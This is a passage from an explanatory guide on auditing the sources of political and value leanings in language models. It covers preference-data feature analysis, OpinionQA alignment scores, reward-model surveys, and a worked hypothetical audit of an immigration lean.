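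The similar totals in the last two rows can't establish that HH-RLHF has almost no value gap. If raters preferred a supportive answer in half of the pairs and an opposing one in the other half, the totals would match even if every pair had a wide gap, so an auditor should measure the gap within each pair. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens of each conversation. In longer conversations, it may never have reached the final answer, which is the only part that differs between the two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation.

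*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a more informative method. It distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the paired answers differ, from the preferences raters expressed.

For each pair of answers, the researchers turned both answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then broke each difference into about four recognizable features, out of 32 available. A language model described each feature, for example as "uses emojis", and the researchers kept the descriptions that also fitted new pairs. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

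A developer can do every step except the final estimate before collecting any ratings, and so learn in advance what raters will be able to choose between. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the answers differed mainly in style and in whether the model engaged with a topic such as abortion. In Community Alignment, where one model had written four deliberately diverse answers, they differed more in content.

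The expressed preferences varied a great deal among the seven datasets in the study. These are some of them, including results from LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of being preferred |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
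| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

A developer who mixes LMArena with HH-RLHF is therefore combining nearly opposite views on refusals. The features captured about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing, so they leave out a fair amount of what raters cared about. They are also only correlated with raters' choices.

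When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to what users had asked. An auditor who saw only the result could easily conclude that the raters didn't care about the environment, though 75 percent of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model could also learn to penalize the subject everywhere, including in conversations where it matters, in which case the ratings would have given the model a value that few of the raters held.

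### Survey questions for the finished model

The OpinionQA survey questions, which Liu and colleagues used to build their political mixtures, come from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They collected 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, along with the answers of 60 American social groups. They gave each question to a model and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. The score for how closely a model matches a group on one question is

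$$A = 1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{group}})}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement of probability that would turn one set of answers into the other. Moving all of it by one option counts as 1. The overall score is the average across questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose a group's answers split 40/30/20/10 across four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that reverses these shares has a distance of 1 and scores 0.67. A model that always gives the group's most popular answer also scores 0.67, while one that picks at random scores 0.83. A high score may therefore mean only that a model answers almost at random, so an auditor should compare every score with the score for random answers.

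Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. The pretrained models' answers were closest to those of moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with lower incomes. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. One of these models typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. It did this when it expressed approval of President Biden, although Democrats were more divided.

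The researchers noted that these groups "line up with" the young, college-educated contractors in OpenAI's InstructGPT survey. The match is weak evidence that the contractors passed on their opinions. The survey was small, its published results leave out politics and income, and most respondents weren't American, whereas OpinionQA records the opinions of US residents. With 60 groups to compare, one will always come closest. The shift could also have come from the guidelines or from OpenAI's own researchers. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the pretrained models, so human feedback doesn't always move a model toward the opinions of liberal graduates.

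Another objection is that multiple-choice tests can record opinions a user would rarely see. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) tested ten models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Researchers usually add an instruction that forces the model to pick an option. Without it, models often gave answers that fitted none of the options, and the forced answers differed substantially from the free ones. In OpinionQA, feedback-trained models declined to answer as little as 1 or 2 percent of the time, although developers had encouraged them to avoid taking sides.

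Researchers disagree about which way the format distorts the results. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which models' survey answers became nearly random after a correction for the order and labels of the options, and another in which models' cultural leanings grew stronger when the models could answer freely. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) defends surveys because social scientists learn from them even though people are inconsistent too. That is fair, but an auditor can easily ask each question with the options in both orders and again with no options. A lean that appears in all three versions is much more likely to affect users.

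### Survey questions for the reward model

A reward model only assigns scores, so it can't refuse a question or give an off-topic answer. Yang (2025) made use of this in *Reward Model Perspectives* by having seven open reward models score every option for 493 OpinionQA questions, and did something similar with PRISM. Yang then used a formula called softmax to turn each question's scores into percentages that add up to 100, and compared these with people's answers.

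How closely a reward model matched a social group depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. But the seven models mostly matched the same groups better. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between their rankings of groups was 0.67, and it reached 0.91 for income groups. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, unlike OpenAI's models in the earlier study.

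Part of this may come from the measure, which turns rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 into 29, 26, 24 and 21 percent, but rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 into 64, 24, 9 and 3 percent. The ranking is the same, but a model with the first set of rewards appears undecided and one with the second appears opinionated. An undecided model automatically comes closest to groups whose members are divided. A group that splits 30/25/25/20 scores 0.95 against a perfectly even spread, while one that splits 70/20/7/3 scores 0.64. If several of the seven models gave nearly equal rewards, they would rank the groups alike without favoring anyone's opinions.

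In the formula for preference optimization, the trained model depends on how far apart the rewards for two answers are, not only on which is higher. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the favored answer by 2.7, and a lead of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. The formula therefore doesn't support Yang's argument that only the ranking matters because reward models that rank answers alike will train the same model. An auditor should look at the rewards and the $\beta$ used in training.

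Yang also told the reward models which group to answer for, and this barely changed the match. The study used models from 2024 or earlier and checked the effect of formatting on only one question. The options were also short survey answers, while a chatbot's reward model scores whole replies.

A survey of a reward model can show which way its scores would push a chatbot, but it can't show that the raters were responsible for that direction. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same ratings differed depending on the pretrained model they were built from.

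### Saved versions and retraining

To find out when a lean appeared, an auditor needs the versions of the model saved after pretraining, SFT and preference optimization. The pretrained version is the hardest to survey because it may not answer the question. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to each prompt to encourage an answer. Other prompt wordings might produce a different lean, so the auditor should try several.

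Sampled answers can also miss changes in what a model rarely writes. If training raises the probability of an argument against immigration from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the argument still probably won't appear in a few hundred samples. The auditor can detect the change by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the same prewritten answers before and after training. Christian and colleagues similarly compared the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, treating the differences in log probability as a kind of hidden reward.

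Comparing versions of a model shows which training stage changed it, but not whether the data, the algorithm or its settings caused the change. To isolate the data's effect, the auditor has to change one source, keep everything else the same and retrain, as the Google DeepMind team did when it swapped teacher models' answers. Repeating each run a few times shows how much the results vary by chance.

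Movva and colleagues audited ratings from LMArena. They suspected that raters' dislike of refusals was making reward models unsafe, so they reversed the preference in up to 1,000 comparisons where refusal was most pronounced. After retraining, a small reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Its other scores didn't change significantly. The reversed ratings had clearly contributed to the problem, though the researchers tested only a reward model and not a chatbot trained with it.

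### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor asks a model 200 questions about immigration and defines its lean as the percentage of supportive answers minus the percentage of opposing ones. After SFT, 45 percent of answers are supportive and 25 percent opposing, a lean of 20 points. After preference optimization, the figures are 47 and 23 percent, a lean of 24 points. These figures alone do not establish that the writers contributed 20 points and the raters 4.

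The auditor should first check whether the 4-point rise could be chance. If the change varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95 percent interval is

$$4 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{30}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 4 \pm 4.2$$

which includes zero. The auditor writes 600 more questions and gets the same averages. The interval is now about 2 to 6 points, so the rise is probably real. The auditor then runs five more tests:

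| Test | Result | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the pretrained model | Lean of 8 | The whole lean began with SFT |
| Profile the 600 demonstrations about immigration | Lean of 28 in 450 by a teacher model, 4 in 150 by people | Human writers supplied most of the lean in these demonstrations |
| Have new writers replace the teacher's 450 answers, then repeat SFT | Lean of 9 instead of 20 | The teacher's answers made no difference |
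| Assign preferences at random, then repeat preference optimization | Lean stays at 20 | Any further training would have caused the rise |
| Remove the 40 comparisons between opposite stances, then repeat preference optimization | Lean still rises to 24 | Raters' choices between those stances caused the rise |

Surveying the pretrained model can't by itself establish much about the source of the lean. Even if that model had leaned 20 points, SFT might have preserved the lean or replaced it with an equal one. Replacing the teacher's answers is more informative. It removes 11 points and leaves 9, close to the pretrained model's 8. This suggests that the remaining lean comes from pretraining, but it could also come from the teacher's demonstrations on other subjects, which the auditor left in place.

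The auditor also shouldn't divide the 20 points into 8 from pretraining and 12 from SFT, because the two contributions may not simply add. Suppose the auditor repeats SFT with the original demonstrations on another company's pretrained model, which has no lean, and gets 18 points. In that case, the demonstrations can produce nearly the whole lean even in a model that had none after pretraining.

The 4-point rise disappeared when the auditor assigned preferences at random, so it depended on the raters' choices. But it remained when the auditor removed the comparisons between answers that took opposite stances. A likely explanation is that raters preferred a warm tone, and warm answers were more often supportive. The auditor could test this by reversing the preferences in the comparisons where tone differed most.

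The raters may not have been neutral about immigration. In the 40 comparisons between opposite stances, they chose the supportive answer 26 times, or 65 percent. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50 to 80 percent. If they did favor support by 65 to 35, and every comparison had been between opposite stances, preference optimization at a $\beta$ of 0.1 could have multiplied the odds of a supportive answer over an opposing one by nearly 500. The rise was small at least partly because so few comparisons offered opposite stances.

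Suppose the records show that most of the raters were university graduates, and that the finished model's answers match graduates' answers more closely than any other group's. Yet most of the model's lean toward graduates' views was there before these raters saw any answers, and much of it came from the teacher model. The teacher may have learned its views from graduates who rated answers for another company, and checking this would require that company's records.
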